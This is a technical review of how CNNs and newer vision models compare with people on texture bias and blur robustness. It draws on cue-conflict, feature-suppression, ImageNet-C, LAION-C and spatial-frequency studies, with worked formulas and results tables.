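The shuffling experiment is strong evidence against texture bias if the term means that CNNs classify photographs by surface pattern alone. If it means that they use local detail more than global shape, Burgert and colleagues have mostly renamed the same finding. Their standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the large pieces of an object were shuffled, but only 28% when the small pieces were. Geirhos and colleagues would count small repeating shapes as texture, but a single ear or beak does not repeat, so "local shape" is the better name for it.

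Comparing the standard ResNet-50 with people also leads to a different conclusion from comparing cues within the network. When the texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the network lost about 20%, ten times as much. With the 6 × 6 shuffle, people lost 24% and the network lost 72%, three times as much. The factor of ten is only approximate because people were nearly perfect on the smoothed pictures. Even so, the network needed fine texture more than people did, so the paper's title fits the comparison between cues better than the comparison with people.

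Burgert and colleagues make a firmer case that the architecture does not fix how much a network relies on a cue. When they trained the same ResNet-50 design on satellite and aerial photographs, where classes such as farmland differ mainly in their surface, smoothing the texture greatly reduced performance. On most of their medical datasets, the most distinctive drop came from removing colour.

### Showing each cue by itself

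Kim and colleagues built a test called REFINED-BIAS around 20 ImageNet categories. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The researchers collected 300 photographs per category.

To make a shape picture, they isolated the object, blurred its inside to suppress the texture, and drew the remaining contours as white lines on black. To make a texture picture, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, so that none included its outline, and rearranged them without leaving a visible grid. They then discarded unclear pictures by hand. Each picture contains only one cue, so shape and texture never conflict.

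The score uses all 1,000 labels. If r is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking for one picture, that picture earns 1 / r, and the sensitivity to a cue is the average over N pictures:

sensitivity = (1 / N) · Σ (1 / r)

The model scores 1 when it ranks the correct class first, 0.5 when it ranks it second and 0.01 when it ranks it hundredth. Three pictures with these ranks would give a sensitivity of 1.51 / 3, or about 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be one in three, since second and hundredth place would both count as equally wrong. Kim and colleagues define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities.

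People found these pictures much clearer than the style-transfer ones. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all raters give the same answers and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For the two tests, they obtained:

| | Shape: agreement | Shape: accuracy | Texture: agreement | Texture: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 99% | 0.80 | 87% |
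| Style-transfer pictures | 0.73 | 78% | 0.29 | 42% |

Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 for the same network on the style-transfer pictures. The sensitivities in their tables, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give a preference of 0.50. By either figure, the network recognised the two kinds of picture about equally well.

It doesn't follow that ResNet-50 would give the two cues equal weight in one picture. The researchers chose categories and pictures in which both cues were easy to recognise, which tends to bring the ratio close to one half for any competent observer. With the human accuracies in the table, the same formula gives people a shape preference of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.87), or 53%, yet people almost always follow shape when the cues conflict. The REFINED-BIAS ratio compares the ability to recognise shape with the ability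 to recognise texture, so it can't contradict a result about which cue an observer follows when the two conflict.

### The odd case of adversarial training

The two tests disagree most about adversarial training. This method slightly alters each training picture in a way chosen to make the network fail, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Kim and colleagues compared 12 ResNet-50s trained this way with an ordinary one. On the style-transfer pictures, one trained with relatively large alterations had a shape bias of 74%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. On REFINED-BIAS, it was less sensitive than the ordinary network to both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57). By the older test, this network was much more like people than the ordinary one was, although it was worse at recognising objects from their contours.

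Kim and colleagues attribute the high shape bias to an error in the older test, because they expected adversarial training to affect neither cue. That expectation doesn't show that the test is wrong. The network may really follow shape more often when the cues conflict, perhaps because it ignores the faint patterns that style transfer produces while still recognising a bold patch of strawberry. Their result also depends on the categories used. When they repeated the test with categories that have no distinctive shape or texture, adversarial training changed preference significantly, and the effects of training methods meant to encourage shape were no longer significant.

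The case does show that a model can have a high shape bias without recognizing shapes well. Doshi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using pairs of pictures that contain the same pieces in different arrangements.

### Matching shapes that have no texture

In *ShapeY*, Nam, Rios and Mel (2026) removed texture from the test. They rendered 200 computer models of objects, ten in each of 20 categories, in plain grey on a black background. Each object appears in 341 views that differ in rotation and position, which makes 68,200 pictures.

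In this test, the network matches views of objects instead of naming them. For each view, the researchers find the most similar picture in the collection by comparing the values the network computes before its class scores. The match is correct if it shows the same object. Since an almost identical view would always be the most similar, they exclude views of the same object that are too close to the first. A typical setting requires a rotation of at least 27 degrees between the two views.

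A ResNet-50 made errors in 35% of matches when the object tilted forwards or backwards by that much, and in nearly 45% when it also turned to the side. It sometimes matched objects with nothing in common, such as a train and a pistol. Another test changed the background. In its harder version, the correct object appeared on a light background while all the others stayed on black. Even when the options included exactly the same view of the object, the network picked a different object nearly 60% of the time.

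The grey objects look nothing like ImageNet photographs, so their unfamiliarity might explain the errors. To check this, Nam and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained one new layer to sort its outputs into the 20 categories. The layer reached 86% accuracy, which suggests the network had encoded enough information to tell the categories apart. Matching is a stricter task than naming, because every view must lie closer to another view of the same object than to any of the thousands of others.

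The researchers tested 321 networks. The best, a transformer called DINOv2, matched 62% of views to the right object when the views differed in both tilt and rotation within the picture. The ordinary ResNet-50 matched 53%. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, which has a high shape bias on the style-transfer pictures, matched only 27%. The ordinary network was trained with a more elaborate recipe, so the repainted photographs may not explain the whole difference, but there is no sign that they helped.

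ShapeY can't show whether a network prefers texture, because its images have none. It does show that these networks aren't good at judging shape even without competing texture.

### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

Much of the dispute comes from treating three different measurements as one. Geirhos and colleagues measured *preference*, the cue an observer follows when two cues disagree. Burgert and colleagues measured *reliance*, the accuracy an observer loses when a cue is missing or damaged. REFINED-BIAS measures *sensitivity*, how well an observer can recognise an object from one cue alone. ShapeY also measures sensitivity to shape, but by matching views instead of naming objects.

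An observer's preference for a cue can differ widely from its sensitivity to that cue. People prefer shape very strongly, but they lost only about 3% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the large pieces of a photograph, because the pieces were recognisable on their own. People are also sensitive to texture, and named 87% of the texture pictures in REFINED-BIAS. A standard ResNet-50 is about as sensitive to contours as to texture on that test, yet it follows texture in most of the style-transfer pictures.

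Standard ImageNet-trained CNNs classify images by shape less often than people do when shape and texture conflict, and they lose more accuracy than people when fine detail is smoothed or small pieces are out of place. These comparisons hold up best against the objections, none of which explains both differences. The size of the texture preference is much less certain, because the same ResNet-50 design can favour texture or slightly favour shape depending on whether the texture fills the background.

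CNNs don't have a fixed texture bias that comes with their architecture, because the result changes with the training and with the pictures in the test. But the newer experiments don't rule out a texture bias, because neither feature suppression nor REFINED-BIAS makes a network choose between texture and shape.

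## How much does blur harm networks, and how much does it harm people?

When a camera is out of focus or moves during the exposure, the photograph loses its fine detail first. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, measured how much this reduces a CNN's accuracy. They scaled the ImageNet validation photographs so that the shorter side was 384 pixels, blurred them in several ways, and gave them to VGG-16. They imitated defocus with a disc, motion with a straight line, and camera shake with a random curved path. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

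They then fine-tuned the network by continuing its training for three passes through a new mixture of sharp and defocused photographs.

| Blur | Standard VGG-16 | After fine-tuning on defocus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| Defocus, radius 4 pixels | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Defocus, radius 8 pixels | 61.0% | 87.0% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 80.7% |

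Under the strongest defocus, the standard network lost 30 percentage points of accuracy, and fine-tuning regained 26 of them. The blurred photographs therefore still contained most of the information VGG-16 needed, and its design allowed it to use that information. The benefit carried over to camera shake but not to straight-line motion, where accuracy fell slightly. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this is because such motion removes detail in only one direction, whereas defocus removes it in all directions.

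Gaussian blur with σ = 4 reduced the standard network's accuracy to 62.4%, almost the same accuracy as under blur with a disc of radius 8. The two blur kernels have the same spread, because a disc's standard deviation in any one direction is half its radius. With σ = 8, accuracy fell to 17.4%.

These results also depend on the size of the picture the network receives. The figures above are for photographs shrunk to 256 pixels after blurring, which reduces a σ of 8 to about 5.3. When Vasiljevic and colleagues enlarged the same photographs to 512 pixels, σ grew to about 10.7 and accuracy fell to 3.4%. At 128 pixels, accuracy was 30.2%, although the network did worse on sharp photographs at that size. Shrinking a badly blurred picture can help because it brings the remaining coarse detail closer to the scale of the network's filters.

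### People and networks on the same blurred pictures

Vasiljevic and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell from their results whether 61% is a poor score for a defocused photograph. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, compared people with networks on pictures of ten dog breeds. They recruited 15 people online and excluded one who scored 8% on sharp pictures. The other 14 averaged about 93% on sharp pictures. One set of pictures had five levels of Gaussian blur, from σ = 2 to σ = 10, and another had five levels of random noise. People could look at each picture for as long as they liked and consult sharp examples of each breed while they decided.

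In Dodge and Karam's experiments, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a version of Google's Inception network did about as well as people on sharp pictures and much worse on blurred ones. Fine-tuning on blur helped, but people still did much better. Blur harmed people more than noise did, whereas the opposite was true of the networks. Blur and noise have no common unit, so the human result alone could come from the ranges that Dodge and Karam chose. The reversal is harder to explain that way, because people and networks were tested on the same ranges. The reversal suggests that the human advantage was larger for noise than for blur.

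The scoring somewhat favoured people. Observers first saw each picture at its strongest distortion, and if they got it right, they received credit for all the weaker levels too. Someone who guessed at random among ten breeds, guessing afresh at each level, would score 10% at the strongest level but 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% at the weakest of the five. A network that gives the same answer at every level gains nothing from these extra attempts, and the standard networks tended to put heavily distorted pictures into only one or two breeds.

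Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, repeated the comparison in a laboratory with eight people and easier categories, such as elephants, flamingos and butterflies. Each picture was visible for only 100 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement. People scored 99.3% on sharp pictures. With blur up to σ = 10, they again did far better than networks trained only on sharp pictures. Networks tuned on distorted pictures came close to people at most blur levels but fell behind at the strongest, where the scoring allowed no extra attempts. Long viewing therefore can't explain the whole human advantage in the first study. But no noise mask followed the pictures, so the brain could keep processing them after they disappeared.

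Geirhos and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2018, with 82,880 trials and twelve kinds of distortion. The procedure, which was later reused for the cue-conflict pictures, had 200 milliseconds of viewing, a noise mask and 16 categories. For the blur condition, six people saw greyscale photographs with Gaussian blur of up to σ = 40. Each person classified 160 photographs at every blur level, and nobody saw the same photograph twice. ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet were less accurate than people under blur, and the gap was wider than for low contrast.

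As the distortions grew stronger, the networks also used fewer and fewer of the categories. Geirhos and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that go to one category. An observer who uses all 16 categories equally often has an entropy of 4 bits, and one who splits the answers equally between "dog" and "bird" has an entropy of 1 bit. People kept using the categories about equally even when they made many mistakes, but the networks did not. With strong noise, for example, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

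Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s from scratch on distorted images. Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, which seems to conflict with Dodge and Karam's results. The amount of training data probably explains the difference. Dodge and Karam fine-tuned their networks for the dog breeds on 250 photographs, while Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet.

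Training on one distortion rarely helped with another and sometimes made performance worse. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on noise that changes every pixel by a random amount. Even networks trained on eight kinds of distortion scored only 11% to 14% on whichever of these two kinds of noise was left out of their training, while networks trained on that noise scored above 70%. Later work on blur training has faced the same problem.

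### A standard test without people

Before 2019, researchers chose their own blurs and strengths, which made networks difficult to compare across studies. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a shared test called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to the ImageNet validation photographs. Four of the kinds are blurs:

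- Defocus blur imitates a camera that is out of focus.
- Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass.
- Motion blur imitates a camera that moves quickly.
- Zoom blur imitates a camera that moves rapidly towards the object.

The main score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet. If E(s) is the share of wrong answers at strength s, the corruption error for one kind of damage is

CE = Σ E(s) for the network / Σ E(s) for AlexNet

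Each sum adds the error rates at all five strengths. A network with error rates of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, which add up to 300, would score 75% if AlexNet's rates added up to 400. A lower score is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

ResNet-50's error rate was 75% of AlexNet's for defocus blur, 78% for motion blur, 80% for zoom blur and 89% for glass blur. On undamaged photographs it was 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% compared with 43.5%), so ResNet-50's advantage was much smaller on blurred photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which subtracts each network's error on undamaged photographs before dividing by AlexNet's. By that measure, networks became no more robust between AlexNet and ResNet, because the later networks started from a higher accuracy and lost at least as much of it.

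ImageNet-C has no human scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that people are not confused by many kinds of image damage, including blur, but didn't measure this.

### Larger training sets and unfamiliar distortions

By 2021 the gap between people and the best models had narrowed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including one set of blurred pictures, in 85,120 trials. The best models matched or exceeded people on most of the sets. The largest benefit came from more training pictures rather than a new architecture. Standard models trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did much better than the same kinds of model trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million.

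This time several people saw exactly the same pictures, so the researchers could also ask whether people and models failed on the same ones. They used error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

In this formula, o is the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. Models generally made the same mistakes as one another and different mistakes from people. Larger training sets reduced the gap between models and people on some of the picture sets.

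Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that blur is no longer new to models trained on pictures from the web. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, and easily found examples that resembled the blur, noise and compression damage in ImageNet-C. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it has already trained on similar pictures.

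Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, another changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern, and a third, called "glitch", shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colours. In the laboratory, 19 people classified 11,400 of these pictures into 16 categories. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 100 or 200 milliseconds in the earlier laboratory experiments. The table gives accuracy averaged over five distortion strengths.

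| Observer | All six distortions | Glitch | Brightness checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47.0% | 71.0% | 53.1% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet only) | 19.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (CNN trained on web pictures) | 54.8% | 71.8% | 77.4% |
| EVA-G (large transformer) | 67.5% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 65.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 46.2% | 84.4% |

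The best models matched the best people on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. Familiarity can't easily explain this, so large models have probably become more robust in general. They may also use cues that people ignore. When small picture patches covered about 92% of the object, some models still named it, probably from the background.

The table also shows that the convolutional design isn't the main obstacle. ConvNeXt-XXL is a CNN and did almost as well as the best person, while ResNet-50, also a CNN, got less than half the average person's score. But none of LAION-C's six distortions is blur, so it can't show that models now beat people on blurred pictures.

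### Blur in current comparisons

The most direct recent evidence on blur comes from Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, who reanalysed the human results from 2021. An average over all strengths can hide a difference between slight and severe blur, so they rated each condition by how difficult people found it. They first converted each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The difficulty score is

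Δ = (mean logit for distorted pictures − mean logit for undistorted pictures) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the logits for undistorted pictures. If people's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, for example, the logit falls from 2.94 to 1.39. With s = 0.5, Δ is about −3.1.

Xu and colleagues used these scores to sort the conditions into four groups, from those that barely affected people to those that left them performing at chance. They compared people with CNNs, vision transformers and models trained on both pictures and text. In the easiest group, the models were usually more accurate than people. In the third, where recognition is hard but still possible, people often outperformed the models under blur. People therefore seem to keep an advantage mainly when blur is strong but images are still recognisable. The human data are limited, with only four people per condition.

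The older measurements still hold for plain CNNs trained on ImageNet. The VGG-16 that Vasiljevic and colleagues tested, for example, loses a third of its accuracy under strong defocus. But newer training recipes can produce a more robust ResNet-50, as Burgert and colleagues found when they smoothed the texture in photographs.

Larger models lose less, but they do lose accuracy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested two transformers on ImageNet photographs with several strengths of blur:

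| Model | Undamaged | Defocus blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 59.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 86.6% | 82.2% | 82.9% |

CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, lost about 12% of its accuracy under defocus. DINOv2, which learned from 142 million pictures without labels, lost about 5%. CLIP named the pictures by matching them to written labels, while DINOv2 used an added classifier trained for the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their original training. On photographs of food, CLIP's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 81.7% under defocus.

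Liu and colleagues also compared CLIP transformers with CLIP ResNets of similar size. They measured how far damage to a picture moved its embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. The transformers' embeddings moved less under every kind of damage. So architecture seems to matter even when the training method is the same, although they measured the stability of the embeddings rather than the models' accuracy.

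General-purpose AI models can cope with severe blur in some tasks. In an experiment from *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5 and another leading model found a target letter among up to 32 items, even when blur had reduced the letters to smears a few pixels wide. Colour remained visible, however, and finding a letter in a simple display is a different task from naming an object in a photograph.

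A model can answer a question about a blurred picture correctly without getting the answer from the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the numbers a model read from an image changed as the blur increased, yet the model gave the same correct difference between them every time. An answer that stays correct under blur is therefore weak evidence of good vision. The tests covered only three fairly small models, so they don't show how often leading models do this.

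Image size can also make a model look more robust to blur than it is. According to *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), some models first shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels, which mostly removes blur added to the full-size image. For example, a blur of σ = 4 pixels on a photograph 2,240 pixels wide becomes σ = 0.4 at 224 pixels, too little to hide even fine fur. A fair comparison has to state the blur at the size the network receives.

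### Why people may tolerate blur

Most of what people see at any moment is blurry. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and people can make out details ten degrees to the side only if they are roughly five times as large. When people look up from a book to a window, the view can stay blurred for up to about a second while the lens of the eye refocuses. People also see blur through rain and steam, and when they take off glasses they need.

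These facts about vision are well established, but their effect on object recognition is a conjecture. People often see the same object blurred and then sharp within a second or two, as when they notice a cat at the edge of their view and then look at it. This could teach the visual system that both views show the same thing. ImageNet provides far less of this practice because people tend to upload their sharpest photographs, as Vasiljevic and colleagues point out. The idea is plausible because CNNs tolerate defocus much better after fine-tuning on it, but that result doesn't show that people acquire their tolerance in the same way.

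The low resolution of peripheral vision can't have helped people directly in the 2018 experiments, because the pictures were only three degrees wide and appeared at the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest. At most, people could have applied what they had learned from blurry views elsewhere. Peripheral vision also differs from a blurred photograph in other ways. For example, nearby objects interfere with one another.

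Experience with blur probably doesn't fully explain why people handle it better than networks. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also did better on distortions that nobody encounters in daily life, so some of their robustness must be more general. People's preference for shape may contribute, because blur leaves an object's outline roughly where it was. Comparing adults with networks can't separate these explanations, because every adult with normal sight has both a human visual system and a lifetime of experience with blur.

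## Are texture bias and sensitivity to blur the same weakness?

Standard CNNs follow texture where people follow shape, and they lose more accuracy than people do on blurred pictures. Spatial frequency suggests a single cause for both:

1. Texture lies in high spatial frequencies.
2. CNNs depend on those frequencies to recognise objects.
3. Blur removes them.
4. A CNN that follows texture therefore fails on blurred pictures, while people, who follow shape, do not.

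Blur removes high frequencies, but the claims about texture and CNNs are only partly true. The conclusion also has exceptions. Blurring a picture makes many networks follow shape, but some networks that follow shape still do badly on blurred pictures.

### Fine contours and coarse textures

Lieber, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies*, asked people to tell apart artificial textures that imitate natural ones. They blurred the textures, changed their size, or had people view them away from the centre of gaze. The results of all three manipulations showed that people depend strongly on the finest features of a texture. The researchers also found that the images contained more useful information at high frequencies than at low ones.

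This supports the claim about texture, but only as a tendency. Textures can repeat at any scale, and shapes range from the outline of an elephant to the spokes of a bicycle wheel. Blur removes fine detail whether it belongs to a texture or a shape, so it can erase a thin contour and leave a coarse texture intact.

After Gaussian blur, the centre of a line keeps a fraction of its original contrast equal to the area under the bell curve within half the line's width on either side. With σ = 2.5 pixels, a line 5 pixels wide extends one σ each way, so its centre keeps 68% of its contrast. The figures for stripes and fur come from the standard formula for Gaussian blur.

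| Feature | Cue | Contrast left after blur of σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fur that repeats every 4 pixels | Texture | under 0.1% |
| Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels | Texture | 29% |
| Tabby stripes that repeat every 20 pixels | Texture | 73% |
| Whisker or drawn outline, 1 pixel wide | Local shape | 16% |
| Chair leg, 5 pixels wide | Local shape | 68% |

A tabby's coat therefore survives this blur much better than a pencil drawing of the same cat. Even the edge of a large object becomes harder for a CNN to detect. If the brightness jumps by 100 levels from one pixel to the next, this blur reduces the largest step between neighbouring pixels to 16 levels, so a filter 3 pixels wide responds much more weakly.

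Burgert and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 relies mostly on local shape. Blur damages local shape as well as texture, so a CNN could fail on blurred pictures without relying on texture.

### Which frequencies do networks need?

CNNs need some fine detail. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, a network trained only on unfiltered pictures did markedly worse after moderate low-pass filtering, while people did not. But a network that needs fine detail may need coarse information as well. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Even the network that did best with only high frequencies recognised an average of just 9% of pictures.

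*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured the range of frequencies that people and networks use. It used critical band masking, which adds noise to one band of frequencies at a time. If noise in a band ruins recognition, the person or network must have been using that band.

They turned ImageNet photographs grey, reduced the contrast to 20%, and added noise at one of four strengths in one of seven bands, from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was double its lowest. Fourteen people and 76 networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories, with no time limit for the people.

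For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that brought accuracy down to 50%. They scored the band 4 if the faintest noise was enough and 0 if even the strongest was not. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven scores and took its width at half height:

width in octaves = 2s · √(2 ln 2) ≈ 2.35 · s

Here s is the standard deviation of the curve, also in octaves. The width was 1.00 octave for people. For the networks, it ranged from 2.30 octaves for a transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. One octave covers a factor of 2 in frequency, 2.30 octaves a factor of about 5, and 5.98 octaves a factor of 63, almost the whole range tested. The noise bands were an octave wide, so the human band could be somewhat narrower than measured.

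Noise therefore disrupts the networks at frequencies both above and below those people use, so the difference isn't simply that networks use fine detail and people use coarse outlines. Subramanian and colleagues report that people are typically most sensitive to noise at 28 to 56 cycles per image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, these patterns repeat every 4 to 8 pixels, which is fairly fine detail. People can still recognise pictures without it, so they probably use coarser information when they have to.

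Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Band width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and band width, peak frequency and sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51%. The relation is substantial for such simple measurements, but the researchers leave open whether it is causal.

There are reasons to doubt that a wide frequency band causes both texture bias and sensitivity to blur. Adversarial training widened the band, yet Kim and colleagues found that it can raise shape bias to 74%. Tolerance of blur doesn't seem to require a narrow band either, since *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that networks trained on both blurred and sharp pictures recognise objects over a broader range of frequencies.

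The widths also depend on the scoring. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast pictures even without noise, so a fixed threshold of 50% can make every band look critical. Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this and used many more pictures and all 1,000 classes. In their version, the adversarially trained networks had the narrowest bands instead of the widest.

### Pictures that mix two frequency ranges

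Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, built a cue-conflict test by adding the low frequencies of one picture to the high frequencies of another from a different class. They moved the cutoff between low and high until a network was equally likely to choose either class. A network that reaches this point at a lower cutoff needs less low-frequency content to choose the first picture's class.

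The balance point was 0.53 of the highest frequency the pixel grid can hold for an ordinary small ResNet, and 0.37 for a network trained to represent pictures more as a mouse's visual cortex does. The second network also resisted image damage better, but most of its gain was on noise, which adds high frequencies, rather than on blur, which removes them.

Li and colleagues found the same preference for low frequencies in networks that other researchers had made robust by various methods. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* shows that units inside robust networks prefer frequencies closer to those preferred by cells in a monkey's visual cortex.

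The relation was strong on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, and weaker on ImageNet. There, two adversarially trained networks preferred low frequencies but did worse than an ordinary network on damaged pictures, probably because they were already less accurate on undamaged ones. The researchers also trained a network with a fixed blur applied to its input. Some blur made the network more robust, but too much made it worse. They suggest that some features that survive damage in larger pictures are not low-frequency.

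### Blurring only the test pictures

These are mostly comparisons between networks, which differ in many ways besides the frequencies they use. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment by leaving each network unchanged and blurring only the images it classified.

Their main model was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a transformer trained on about two billion captioned web pictures. They tested it on the 17 sets of altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2021 and compared its answers with those of the people who had seen the pictures without added blur.

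| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on the altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred with σ = 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The effect also appeared in most of the other models, including CNNs. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.8 with a blur of σ = 3 and no retraining.

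This is the best evidence that texture bias and fine detail are connected. The weights didn't change, so the loss of high frequencies must have caused the shift. This result also explains how blur can hurt a network on one kind of picture and make its answers more human-like on another. Blurring a photograph of a cat weakens the fur texture that helps the network recognize it, but blurring a picture of a cat with elephant skin weakens the texture that points to the wrong answer.

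But a higher shape bias doesn't show that the model got better at recognising shapes, because it also rises when blur turns texture answers into answers that match neither cue. Wolff and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy fell only modestly, but that figure covers all 17 sets, not just the cue-conflict pictures. Shape bias kept rising with more blur even after error consistency had begun to fall.

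Accuracy can limit error consistency, because a model that makes hardly any mistakes can't share many with people. The blur lowered the model's accuracy to the human level, which left more room for agreement. Lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, since filters that removed low frequencies also reduced accuracy but produced low error consistency.

### The contrast sensitivity function

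A blur of about 2.5 pixels makes a model's mistakes more human, and Wolff and colleagues propose that this is because this amount of blur imitates the early stages of human sight. The lens of the eye blurs the image slightly, and the retina and the first stages of the brain weaken some frequencies further.

The contrast sensitivity function describes the combined effect. To measure it, a researcher shows someone soft stripes and lowers the contrast until the person can barely see them. Sensitivity is 1 divided by that contrast, so a person who can detect stripes at 1% contrast has a sensitivity of 100 at that frequency. The researcher repeats this for stripes of different widths.

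With plenty of viewing time, people are more sensitive to stripes of medium width than to very broad or very fine ones. When the stripes flicker or appear only briefly, their peak sensitivity moves towards broader stripes (lower frequencies), and their sensitivity curve starts to resemble a low-pass filter. People in the 2021 experiments saw each picture for 200 milliseconds.

Wolff and colleagues took a model of contrast sensitivity that Donald Kelly fitted to measurements in 1979. Kelly had used steadily moving or flickering stripes, whereas a picture that appears and vanishes contains a mixture of flicker rates, so they combined Kelly's values over that mixture. They then looked for the Gaussian blur G that came closest to the resulting curve C:

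error = √( ∫ f⁻² · (C(f) − G(f))² df / ∫ f⁻² df )

The factor f⁻² gives more weight to low frequencies, which hold most of the power in natural images. The best fit had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, close to the blur that had produced the highest error consistency. When the researchers used the sensitivity curve itself as the filter, error consistency was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best Gaussian. Their computer search for the best filter produced another low-pass filter, which reached 0.38. That figure may be somewhat too high because they fitted and tested the filter on the same pictures.

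The agreement is impressive, but it doesn't establish that people follow shape because fine detail never reaches the visual cortex. The weighting makes the fit insensitive to fine detail. A mismatch at 1 cycle per degree counts 36 times as much as an equal mismatch at 6 cycles per degree, which is about where this blur halves the contrast. The function also describes the faintest stripes that people can see, but most photographs have much stronger contrast.

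The masking experiment is hard to reconcile with this account too. In a 224-pixel picture, a blur of σ = 2.5 leaves about 15% of the contrast at 28 cycles per image and almost none at 56, yet noise in that range disturbed people the most. The difference may arise because those participants had unlimited viewing time. If so, blur should do less to make a model resemble people who can look for longer. Wolff and colleagues didn't test this, partly because people make too few mistakes to compare when they have more time.

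### Imagen's shape bias of 99%

The same experiment is relevant to a dispute about Imagen, a Google model that generates pictures from text. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned Imagen into a classifier. They added noise to a test picture and had Imagen reconstruct it once for each category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat". Its answer was the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original picture. Imagen's shape bias was 99%, higher than the human average of 96%.

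This raised the possibility that people also recognise objects with some internal model that can generate images. But Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in Imagen's training might be responsible, because it hides fine detail and could teach a model to use coarse structure. They trained a ResNet-50 with similar noise, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. When they also added the noise to the test pictures, shape bias rose to 78%, but accuracy on the 17 sets of altered pictures fell from 56% to 43%. Across 60 models, they found a correlation of 0.59 between shape bias and accuracy on blurred pictures, so one accounts for about 35% of the variation in the other.

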